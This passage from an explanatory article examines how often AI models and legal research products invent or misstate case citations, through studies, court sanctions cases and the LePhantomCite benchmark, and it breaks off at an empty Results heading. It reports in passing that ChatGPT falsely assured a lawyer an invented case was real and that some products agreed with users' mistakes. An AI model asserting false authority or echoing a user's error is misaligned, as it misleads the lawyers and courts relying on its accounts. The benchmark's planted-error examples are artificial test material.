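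They gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had been ChatGPT's free default at different times, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the address belonged to different cases. For example, one answer cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that address is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

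The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001).

Even a low rate of false citations can affect many documents. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, about 13% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one false citation at a rate of 1.23%, and about 53% would at a rate of 6.57%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but newer models cite more cases per document, which would raise the figure for GPT-5.1.

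The newer models' citations are also harder to check. Other courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. A judge may recognise a landmark case at once but will usually have to look up an obscure one.

These rates leave out wrong page numbers, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the argument, so the share of citations with some error must be higher. But the prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so they may be harder than most requests. The experiment also tested only one company's free models.

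### Who chooses the case

The best evidence that this choice matters comes from GPT-3.5, because both groups of researchers tested versions of it. When Dahl and colleagues named a random case and asked for its citation, GPT-3.5 was wrong 64% of the time for Supreme Court cases and over 90% of the time for lower-court cases. When Liu and colleagues let it choose the cases, about 25% of its citations were false. Its tendency to choose landmark cases would account for much of the gap, since it was most likely to get those citations right.

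Let $w_i$ be the share of citations that go to case $i$, and $k_i$ the probability that the model cites that case correctly. The error rate is then

$$
\sum_i w_i\,(1-k_i)
$$

A random test gives every case the same weight, whereas a model writing freely can put most of the weight on cases it knows. Suppose that 1% of cases are famous, and that a model gets 99% of citations to famous cases right but only 10% of the others. In a random test its error rate is

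$$
0.01\times 0.01+0.99\times 0.90\approx 0.89
$$

If it writes a brief in which 99.7% of the citations are to famous cases, the rate is

$$
0.997\times 0.01+0.003\times 0.90\approx 0.013
$$

If the share of famous cases falls to 94%, the error rate rises to about 6%, even if the model's memory is unchanged. GPT-5.1's higher rate could therefore come from citing more obscure cases instead of from poorer memory. But the fame of the cases can't fully explain the higher rate, because the median of 105 came from a GPT-4o model, and GPT-4o models also had the lowest error rates.

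The 1% and 94% figures also measure different things, since the first is a share of all citations and the second is a share of low-scoring answers. The imaginary answer to the New Jersey question would have a 0% hallucination rate by Liu and colleagues' definition but would still count as misleading in Chen and colleagues' test.

Being free to choose helps a model less when it has to support every statement. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) told models to cite a source for each factual claim, then asked follow-up questions. The test has 250 legal questions, and others on research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a mechanic accused of assault wants a witness to testify that the mechanic had talked the night before about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The model must say whether a court would admit this testimony.

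Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, averaged over the four subjects. For the legal questions, a claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, which was a stricter standard than Liu and colleagues'.

Lawyers often restrict the choice of cases in a similar way. Someone who needs a recent decision from a particular district court on a narrow point can't use a famous Supreme Court case instead. The error rate for such requests is probably well above the average for free drafting. The size of the collection may also matter, since the 13 proprietary models in *NitiBench+* (2026) invented almost no sections of Thai statutes when citing from memory.

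### Models of late 2026

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) reports some of the newest results. It uses CaseHOLD, a test that removes a judge's short summary of what a cited case held and has the model choose it from five options.

In one version, with 406 items, the models saw only the cited case's citation. In another, they saw the full passage and could also answer "none of these". For 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

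| Model | Chose the right holding from the citation alone | Picked a holding when none was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53.0% | 67.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 34.7% | 85.6% |

Choosing at random among the five holdings would score 20% in the first column. Assuming the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't identify the holding, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified it without guessing in about 68% of cases and GPT-4o mini in about 18%. That is a large improvement in two years. But recognising a holding among five is easier than stating it, and some court had cited every case in the test, so these cases are probably better known than a random sample.

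The second column reflects abstention more than memory. When Demir replaced the names and citations with fictitious ones, accuracy on the original test fell by at most 5.7 points, so the models were mostly relying on the passage. They still tended to pick the closest option when the right one was missing. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence in such wrong picks averaged 0.91, and its expected calibration error was 0.29.

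Treating every answer it gave with confidence below 0.90 as an abstention still removed many of its wrong picks, but finding a suitable threshold requires examples with known answers. Demir also tested Jev, a new kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev picked a holding in only 30% of the items where none was right, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the items that included one, compared with less than 8% for the models that write text.

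All the models in this study are small or cheap, and none had to write a citation. No published results seem to cover how well the leading models of late 2026 cite American cases from memory. Nobody appears to have tested the same current model on both free drafting and questions about random cases, which would show how much the choice of case matters now. Running Liu and colleagues' 92 prompts again would at least show whether the error rate has kept rising since GPT-5.1.

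## Legal research products that retrieve cases before answering

Since late 2023, legal publishers have sold research products that combine a model with retrieval from a legal database, so lawyers who want citations don't have to rely on the model's memory. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both promoted these products as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A working link shows that a case exists, but the case may not support the claim it is cited for.

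### From a question to a linked answer

Suppose a lawyer in California asks whether police may search a car for identification when the driver can't produce any. Legal research companies publish few technical details, but their products generally handle a question like this in these steps.

| Step | What the program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | turns the question into a search | it searches for the wrong legal issue |
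| Search | finds opinions with the same words or a similar meaning | it misses the leading case |
| Ranking | puts the most promising opinions first, sometimes filtering by court or date | it prefers a case from another state, or one that a later court has overruled |
| Passages | copies extracts from those opinions into the model's prompt | an extract leaves out a crucial sentence |
| Answer | has the model write an answer with links to the cases | the model misreads an extract, or links a claim to a case that doesn't support it |

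To search by meaning, a program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. If $\mathbf q$ is the list for the question and $\mathbf d$ the list for a passage, a common measure of their similarity is

$$
\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf q,\mathbf d)=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf d}{\lVert\mathbf q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf d\rVert}
$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The formula doesn't account for whether a case is binding or still good law. An opinion that adopts a rule and a later one that rejects it can get almost the same score.

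*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes failures at several of these steps. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named Luther v. Locke, 2010 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 144868, a real case that a different judge decided. The search probably matched the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short order, and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. A similarity search always has a closest match, so a product needs another rule to recognise a question with a false premise.

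Another question was about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. The program would have had to do some legal reasoning before it could search for the right material.

Errors at separate steps also add up. If a product found the right case, judged whether it was still good law and read it, and did each step correctly 90% of the time, only about 73% of its answers would be right.

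### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, released their first results in May 2024. They had registered their 202 questions before the test, to avoid choosing ones that made the products fail. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on a recent change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts about a case, such as who wrote the opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

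"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products on legal questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. The paper also tested GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison.

The researchers graded every answer by hand and marked it incorrect if it contained a single false statement. If an answer was correct, they checked whether its citations supported its main claims. For example, if the question is whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "yes" with a citation to Obergefell v. Hodges is correct and grounded. Citing Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, would make the same answer misgrounded, and citing nothing would make it ungrounded.

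An answer was accurate if it was correct and grounded. It was incomplete if it was correct but ungrounded, or if the product didn't answer the question. It was hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, so misrepresenting a real case counted as a hallucination. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and reached the same final category 85% of the time.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
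|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the two from Thomson Reuters did so mainly because they gave fewer complete answers. Their complete answers were about as likely to contain a hallucination as GPT-4's, and only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable.

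Part of the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw comes from the length of their answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a false statement. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, compared with Westlaw's 44%. By this rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap.

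Retrieval helped most with obscure facts. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, GPT-4 hallucinated 16 times, Lexis+ AI eight times and Westlaw five times, though Westlaw also gave 13 incomplete answers. On 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the four factors of fair use, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Lexis+ AI never and Westlaw nine times. These sets of questions are small, but the pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' account of memory. For well-known rules, retrieval adds little and can introduce errors from the cases it finds.

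The products also did poorly on some questions that needed only a database lookup. When asked for the full citations of ten named cases, Lexis+ AI got five right, Ask Practical Law AI two, Westlaw one and GPT-4 none. A citation that left out the court or the year counted as wrong. Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 18 of the 20 questions about a case's author or year, although its database presumably holds both. Fanar-Sadiq avoids such failures by handling requests for a particular verse with ordinary code.

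These percentages are shares of answers, so they can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' much lower rates for ChatGPT's free models, which are shares of citations and cover only false names and addresses.

### An overruled case behind a valid link

Lexis+ AI wrongly stated that police looking for identification in a car may make a limited search of places where the driver could have hidden a wallet. It added that the court in Arturo D. had upheld such a search. It cited People v. Lopez, 8 Cal. 5th 353, as support, but Lopez overruled Arturo D.

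Most automatic checks would pass this citation, because the address exists and belongs to a case called People v. Lopez. A program that searched the opinion for "Arturo D." would find the name. Lawyers also use citators, databases that record how later courts have treated a case, but a citator entry for Lopez wouldn't show that Lopez had rejected the rule. The lawyer would have to look up Arturo D. or read Lopez.

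The error may have arisen when the program selected its extracts. A court that overrules a decision usually describes the old rule first, so an extract from Lopez could contain the rule without the rejection. It's also possible that the extract included the rejection and the model failed to account for it. Lexis+ AI shows which documents it retrieved but not which extracts the model received, so an outsider can't tell which of these happened.

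Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the program added citations after the model had written its answer, and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged. If so, the program kept the false claim but omitted the citation that would have warned the reader.

Other errors came from misreading. Westlaw's product generated the claim that the court in Bragg v. Linden Research, 487 F. Supp. 2d 593, had recognised "participants' full intellectual property protection" for what they made in the online game Second Life. Those words are on page 595 of the opinion, so a check of the quotation and its pinpoint citation would have found nothing wrong. But the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

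Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the retrieved documents to judge what had contributed to each hallucination. Some had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that doesn't apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

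Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw often found relevant cases and then described them wrongly, so it would have gained more from a better model.

### The companies' objections

The first version of the Stanford study didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics thought it unfair to compare Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which was never meant for general research. One question in the paper was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, though she had joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' summary of the study, Ask Practical Law AI answered that she dissented because of her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to the Westlaw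 product, which correctly answered that she hadn't dissented.

In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who manages Practical Law, wrote that the company had designed the tool to decline questions that its guides don't cover. That design explains many of its 128 incomplete answers but not its 34 hallucinations. In one, the tool answered that courts in the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. According to the guide it cited, the circuit's appeals court had found such a ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test, so the same answer would probably be right today.

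Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. Colbert wrote that the company provided access in the days before publication, after the researchers offered it an advance copy, but the paper says access came after the first release. The researchers tested the Westlaw product in late May 2024, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

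Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found the Westlaw product about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). The mix of questions could explain some of the difference, since Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and don't present their rates as estimates for ordinary use. But the unusual questions can't explain all of it, because Westlaw also hallucinated on 27 of the 80 general questions (34%).

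LexisNexis objected mainly to the definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that its promise covered only "linked" citations, which a user can open and read. He added that LexisNexis had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company also promoted the study's favourable comparison with its competitor.

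Magesh and colleagues respond that a product could keep the promise about links by citing Brown v. Board of Education, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question. This is a good reason not to rely on the promise, but it doesn't show that the promise was false. They don't count invented cases separately, so their study doesn't show how often these products produced one. They do mention another writer's 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

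### Later tests

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compares three newer legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who didn't use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing which system wrote each one.

Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. On sources, they averaged six points higher than ChatGPT. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test compared legal databases with the open web and doesn't show how much retrieval helps.

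The scores also don't show how often a product invented a case. Under the grading rules, a response with some of the right sources and some erroneous ones gets one point out of three for sources. If it was otherwise perfect, its total would be

$$
0.5\times 1+0.4\times\tfrac13+0.1\times 1\approx 0.73
$$

A product that put one invented case in every answer could therefore score 73%, just below the lowest AI average. These scores measure overall quality, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate.

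The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were short. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, they scored 18% because they cited only one court ruling and didn't explain the exceptions. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an "unlicensed broker" in California, they recognised that it concerned securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% on that question, and some searched for real estate law instead.

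The Vals AI results can't update the Stanford figures because they cover neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both companies declined to take part and that a third large provider, vLex, withdrew before publication. Because Vals AI lets companies withdraw, the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also has a business relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

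A test of models rather than products suggests the reading step has improved. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported, contradicted or didn't address a claim. A model wrote the 3,396 claims in the style of the short explanations lawyers put in brackets after a citation. It made many of them false, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge.

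The best models classified up to 97% of the claims correctly. They were worse at detecting that an opinion didn't address a claim than that it contradicted one, and did worst when the claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the opinion never cited. Unlike the Vals score, this test counts unsupported claims separately. A model this accurate would probably catch many errors like the one about Second Life if it were given the whole opinion.

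It might still miss the error about car searches. Given only the opinion in Arturo D., a model would correctly find that it supports the old rule, but the opinion can't show that a later court overruled it. A product has to get that information from a citator or the later case. Lexis+ AI found the later case and still gave the wrong answer.

### Distorted claims in general web search

Real links can also accompany false claims outside law. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with web search, then downloaded the pages the models cited. GPT-4o mini compared each cited sentence with its source. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations, the sentence distorted the source or had no support in it, and 27.1% of the citations were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

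The two problems often occurred in different models. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of its citations. A Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time but misrepresented them in only 12.3% of its citations. A link to an official website is therefore weak evidence that the sentence before it is accurate.

Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because they could download only 58% of the pages and most of the missing ones were on forums. That argument is reasonable for the rate of unsuitable sources but less convincing for the rate of distortion, because a faithful citation would look invented if the page had changed or the download had missed part of it.

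## Court filings with invented quotations

Lawyers sometimes file briefs containing false citations from an AI system. When a judge notices, the court's opinion often describes each error in enough detail for a reader to tell which ones a lookup would have caught.

### Invented cases

The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers' brief relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339, and Petersen v. Iran Air, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121.

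The court traced the Varghese citation to J.D. v. Azar, an unrelated decision that begins on page 1291, so a lookup for a case beginning on the cited page, 1339, would have found nothing. The citation given for Petersen is that of a real case, United States v. ISS Marine Services, so a lookup would have returned a case with a different name.

One of Mata's lawyers tried to check Varghese by asking ChatGPT whether it was a real case, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and when the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found bad faith partly because the lawyers had kept defending the cases after the airline's warning.

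### Invented words in real cases

Checking only that each citation led to a real case would have helped much less in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), because most of the cited cases were real. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued over unpaid wages and commissions and lost without a trial. On appeal, her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations attributed to court decisions, and 21 of them were fabricated.

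The brief attributed two sentences about a California statute that restricts repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to Schimmel v. Levin, 195 Cal.App.4th 81, 86–87. The case exists at that citation, but the opinion does not mention the statute or summary judgment. The brief also quoted Heckert v. MacDonald as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", although neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the opinion. A program could have caught these misquotations by searching the real opinions for the quoted words, which requires no legal judgement.

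The judges knew of no other case that contained the Schimmel quotation either. In An v. Archblock, another 2025 case, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery searched for "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" and found it neither in the cited case nor in any other, in Delaware or elsewhere. Searching beyond the cited case matters because a real quotation credited to the wrong case is easy to correct, while an invented one leaves the argument without support.

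Searching for quoted words would not have caught every error in Noland's briefs. One brief claimed, without quotation marks, that Peake v. Underwood had called it frivolous to file a second motion of a certain kind without new facts or law, but Peake doesn't discuss such motions.

Noland's lawyer wrote the first drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors. He didn't read the enhanced versions before filing them. A second model can't check a quotation against a court opinion without the opinion's text, and it's unclear whether any of these systems had it.

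The court cites a bankruptcy judge's observation that models are more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support the point. That fits this appeal, in which the brief argued that the trial court had no power to consider a second motion for summary judgment. California's Supreme Court had held in 2005 that the statute doesn't limit a court's power to reconsider its own rulings. Anyone searching real cases for a quotation to support the brief's argument would have had trouble finding one, and would probably have found the 2005 decision that defeated it.

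The lawyer called the errors "citation format irregularities" and said his legal arguments were sound. The court rejected both claims and ruled against his client on every point.

### Removing the quotation marks

A lawyer can also make a false quotation harder to detect while trying to correct it. Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes an example in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

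The corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp. for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have financial interests aligned with it. Perconti is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

A false statement of this kind in quotation marks is a misquotation, and a program can search the opinion for the words. Removing the quotation marks makes it a misrepresentation. A program that checked only citations and quoted words would have passed the corrected version, because its citation is valid and it quotes nothing.

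The lawyer then insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations. She had ruled for his clients on the underlying dispute in February, so the false citations may not have helped their case.

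Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, so inexperience with AI doesn't explain the mistake. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

### Invented testimony

Lawyers also quote trial transcripts, which normally have numbered pages and lines. In State v. Sandoval, a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony. The new lawyer for the defendant, who was serving a life sentence, had used it to summarise the trial. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the lawyer gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".

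Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) summarises the court's September order. The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them supposedly police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people, one of whom, according to the brief, had testified that the defendant threatened him. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own decisions.

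Searching the transcript for the names of the four invented witnesses should have exposed them. The same search would have found the real witnesses, but a reader would still have had to compare their testimony with the brief. Software that looks up published cases can't do either check because its databases lack most trial transcripts, so checking depends on the people who have the trial record, usually the two sides and the court. A failed search is also weaker evidence of invention here than for a Bible verse, since a computer-generated transcript can misspell a name.

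The lawyer gave ChatGPT source material, and it still produced false testimony. It is unclear how much of the transcript ChatGPT processed. The transcript of a long trial can exceed what a model can take in at once, and a model that has seen only part of it may invent plausible testimony to fill the gaps. Asking for a page and line for every statement would at least have made the summary easier to check.

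### What the incident counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of more than 1,000 court decisions from around the world that deal with hallucinated material in filings. He labels the errors as fabricated authorities, false quotations, misrepresented authorities or outdated advice, and one decision can have several labels. Fabricated authorities are the most common. More entries concern people representing themselves than concern lawyers, and a few concern experts or judges.

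Judges sort the errors in much the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) reports that the judge in a Kansas patent case listed nonexistent quotations, nonexistent or incorrect citations, and misrepresentations of real authorities.

The mix of errors in the database partly reflects how easy each type is to notice. An opponent who can't find a case knows at once that something is wrong, but may accept a plausible description of a real case without reading it. Misrepresentations could therefore be more common than invented cases in filings and still be rarer in the database.

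Even people with a strong reason to look for errors miss many of them. Noland's opponents seem to have learned of the false quotations only when the court raised them. In another case, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misused or misquoted its authorities, while the opposing lawyers flagged one nonexistent quotation.

Judges also miss errors. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a California dispute over custody of a dog named Kyra in which the trial court's order cited two nonexistent cases, Twigg and Teegarden. The losing side pointed this out only during the appeal, after the other side's lawyer had cited the cases again. Without the appeal, the order would probably never have appeared in any count of such errors.

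A court may also fail to learn that AI caused an error. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a pleading with fabricated quotations, then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office later found he had concealed his use of AI. If the court had accepted his explanation, the incident would have looked like a clerical error.

The number of entries, $D$, therefore depends on at least three quantities:

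$$
D=N\,h\,d
$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, $h$ is the share of those that contain a false citation or quotation, and $d$ is the share of the faulty filings that somebody notices, a court writes about and the database includes. The error rate is $h$, and a count of incidents can't reveal it without the other two. These imaginary figures all produce 1,000 entries:

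| Filings made with AI | Share with a false citation or quotation | Share of those recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 5% |

Nobody has a count of $N$. Courts don't consistently require people to disclose AI use, and people don't always admit it. A Stanford study, *Detection Objection*, looks for AI-assisted text in state courts, but even a perfect estimate of the amount would supply only one of the missing numbers.

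A rising count doesn't show that models are getting worse, either. If the number of filings made with AI tripled while the error rate halved, the database would grow one and a half times as fast. The *Noland* opinion cites a news article saying that hallucinations are becoming more common, with rates of 30–50% for OpenAI's newest models at the time. Those figures came from OpenAI's own tests, so they aren't error rates for court filings.

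To estimate $h$, researchers could draw a random sample of filings known to involve AI and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. Controlled drafting tests, such as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's, avoid the problem of unnoticed errors because the researchers check all the citations. But they measure what a model writes before a lawyer can correct it, so the rate in filed documents could be lower.

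The breakdown by filer has the same limitation, because the database can't show why people without lawyers appear more often. They may use AI more, check less or have less access to legal databases. Judges and opposing lawyers may also examine their filings more closely.

### How courts have responded

American courts generally allow lawyers to use AI but hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its contents. The California court wrote in *Noland* that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, and it fined Noland's lawyer $10,000. Penalties in 2026 have varied widely. In *Sandoval*, New Mexico's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt, fined him $5,000 and barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end. The lawyer had not told his client about the false material. The court struck the briefs and appointed a public defender, so the client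 will get a new appeal brief. In *Leiske*, Delaware's Chancery Court fined the lawyer $2,500 in November but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. KANW (2026) reports that a New Mexico committee of judges, academics and lawmakers will issue annual recommendations on AI in court.

Some of these rulings also encourage opponents to look for errors. Will's order lets a lawyer report false citations to the court without discussing them with the other side first. The California court declined to make Noland's lawyer pay her opponents, partly because they hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications. If opponents respond by checking more citations, recorded incidents will rise even if briefs contain no more errors.

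## LePhantomCite: AI systems that check the citations in a brief

Opponents and judges miss false citations partly because checking every citation in a brief is slow. By November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 2,000 court decisions, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Researchers are now building AI systems to check citations, such as the one announced in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Liu and colleagues released LePhantomCite, a benchmark for such systems, in June 2026 and revised it in October.

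### Planting the errors

The benchmark has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of these excerpts.

| Error | Number in the benchmark | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
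| Invented address | 158 | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Mismatched address | 189 | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | 177 | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
| Misquotation | 167 | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" |
| Misrepresentation | 416 | "These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge" | "Any private policies cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge under Kansas law" |

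A program invented citations by combining random numbers with the abbreviation of a reporter that doesn't exist. It created mismatches by replacing a case's name or citation with that of another real case. It made both kinds of change throughout a brief, so that a model couldn't spot the error by finding the original name or citation elsewhere in the brief. It also changed pinpoint citations to an earlier page of the same opinion.

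The language model Qwen3-32B produced the other two types. For one, it replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms. For the other, it rewrote statements of what a court had held, for instance by adding a condition or naming the wrong part of the Constitution. A senior legal expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations and agreed with 95% of the labels.

The other 300 texts are the statements of holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study that Liu and colleagues had checked in Westlaw. Since 258 of them were false, about 62% of the benchmark's misrepresentations are mistakes that models really made. But these texts share a recognisable format, a single claim followed by a single citation, and a system that flagged all of them would be right 86% of the time.

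The invented reporter citations are easier to catch than the invented ones in real filings. A list of genuine reporters would expose "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas ChatGPT's citation for Varghese named a real reporter, F.3d. The misquotations keep the meaning of the original, so a reader would probably overlook them more often than the made-up sentences in Noland's brief, but they are no harder to catch for a program that searches the opinion for the exact words.

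### How the agent works

Liu and colleagues tested five models as agents. An agent chooses one action at each step, a program carries it out, and the agent updates a written record with the result. In the record, the agent lists every citation, quotation and statement of law in the excerpt and marks each as pending, correct or hallucinated. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, fetch an opinion, search it for particular words, read part of it or search the web. It has 30 steps to produce a list of the false passages.

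The instructions tell the model to choose the action with the highest expected information gain, an idea from the statistics of designing experiments. Let $\theta$ stand for which citations are false, $h$ for what the agent has found so far, and $o$ for the result of action $a$. The gain is the expected fall in uncertainty:

$$
\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H(\theta\mid h)-\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(\theta\mid h,a,o)\big]
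$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds. If a citation is equally likely to be real or invented and a lookup would settle the matter, the first lookup gains 1 bit and repeating it gains nothing. The model estimates these values without a program to calculate them, and GPT-5 repeated a citation lookup in 39.7% of its runs.

Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. The agent had web search and access to CourtListener but used its own method of choosing steps.

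### Results

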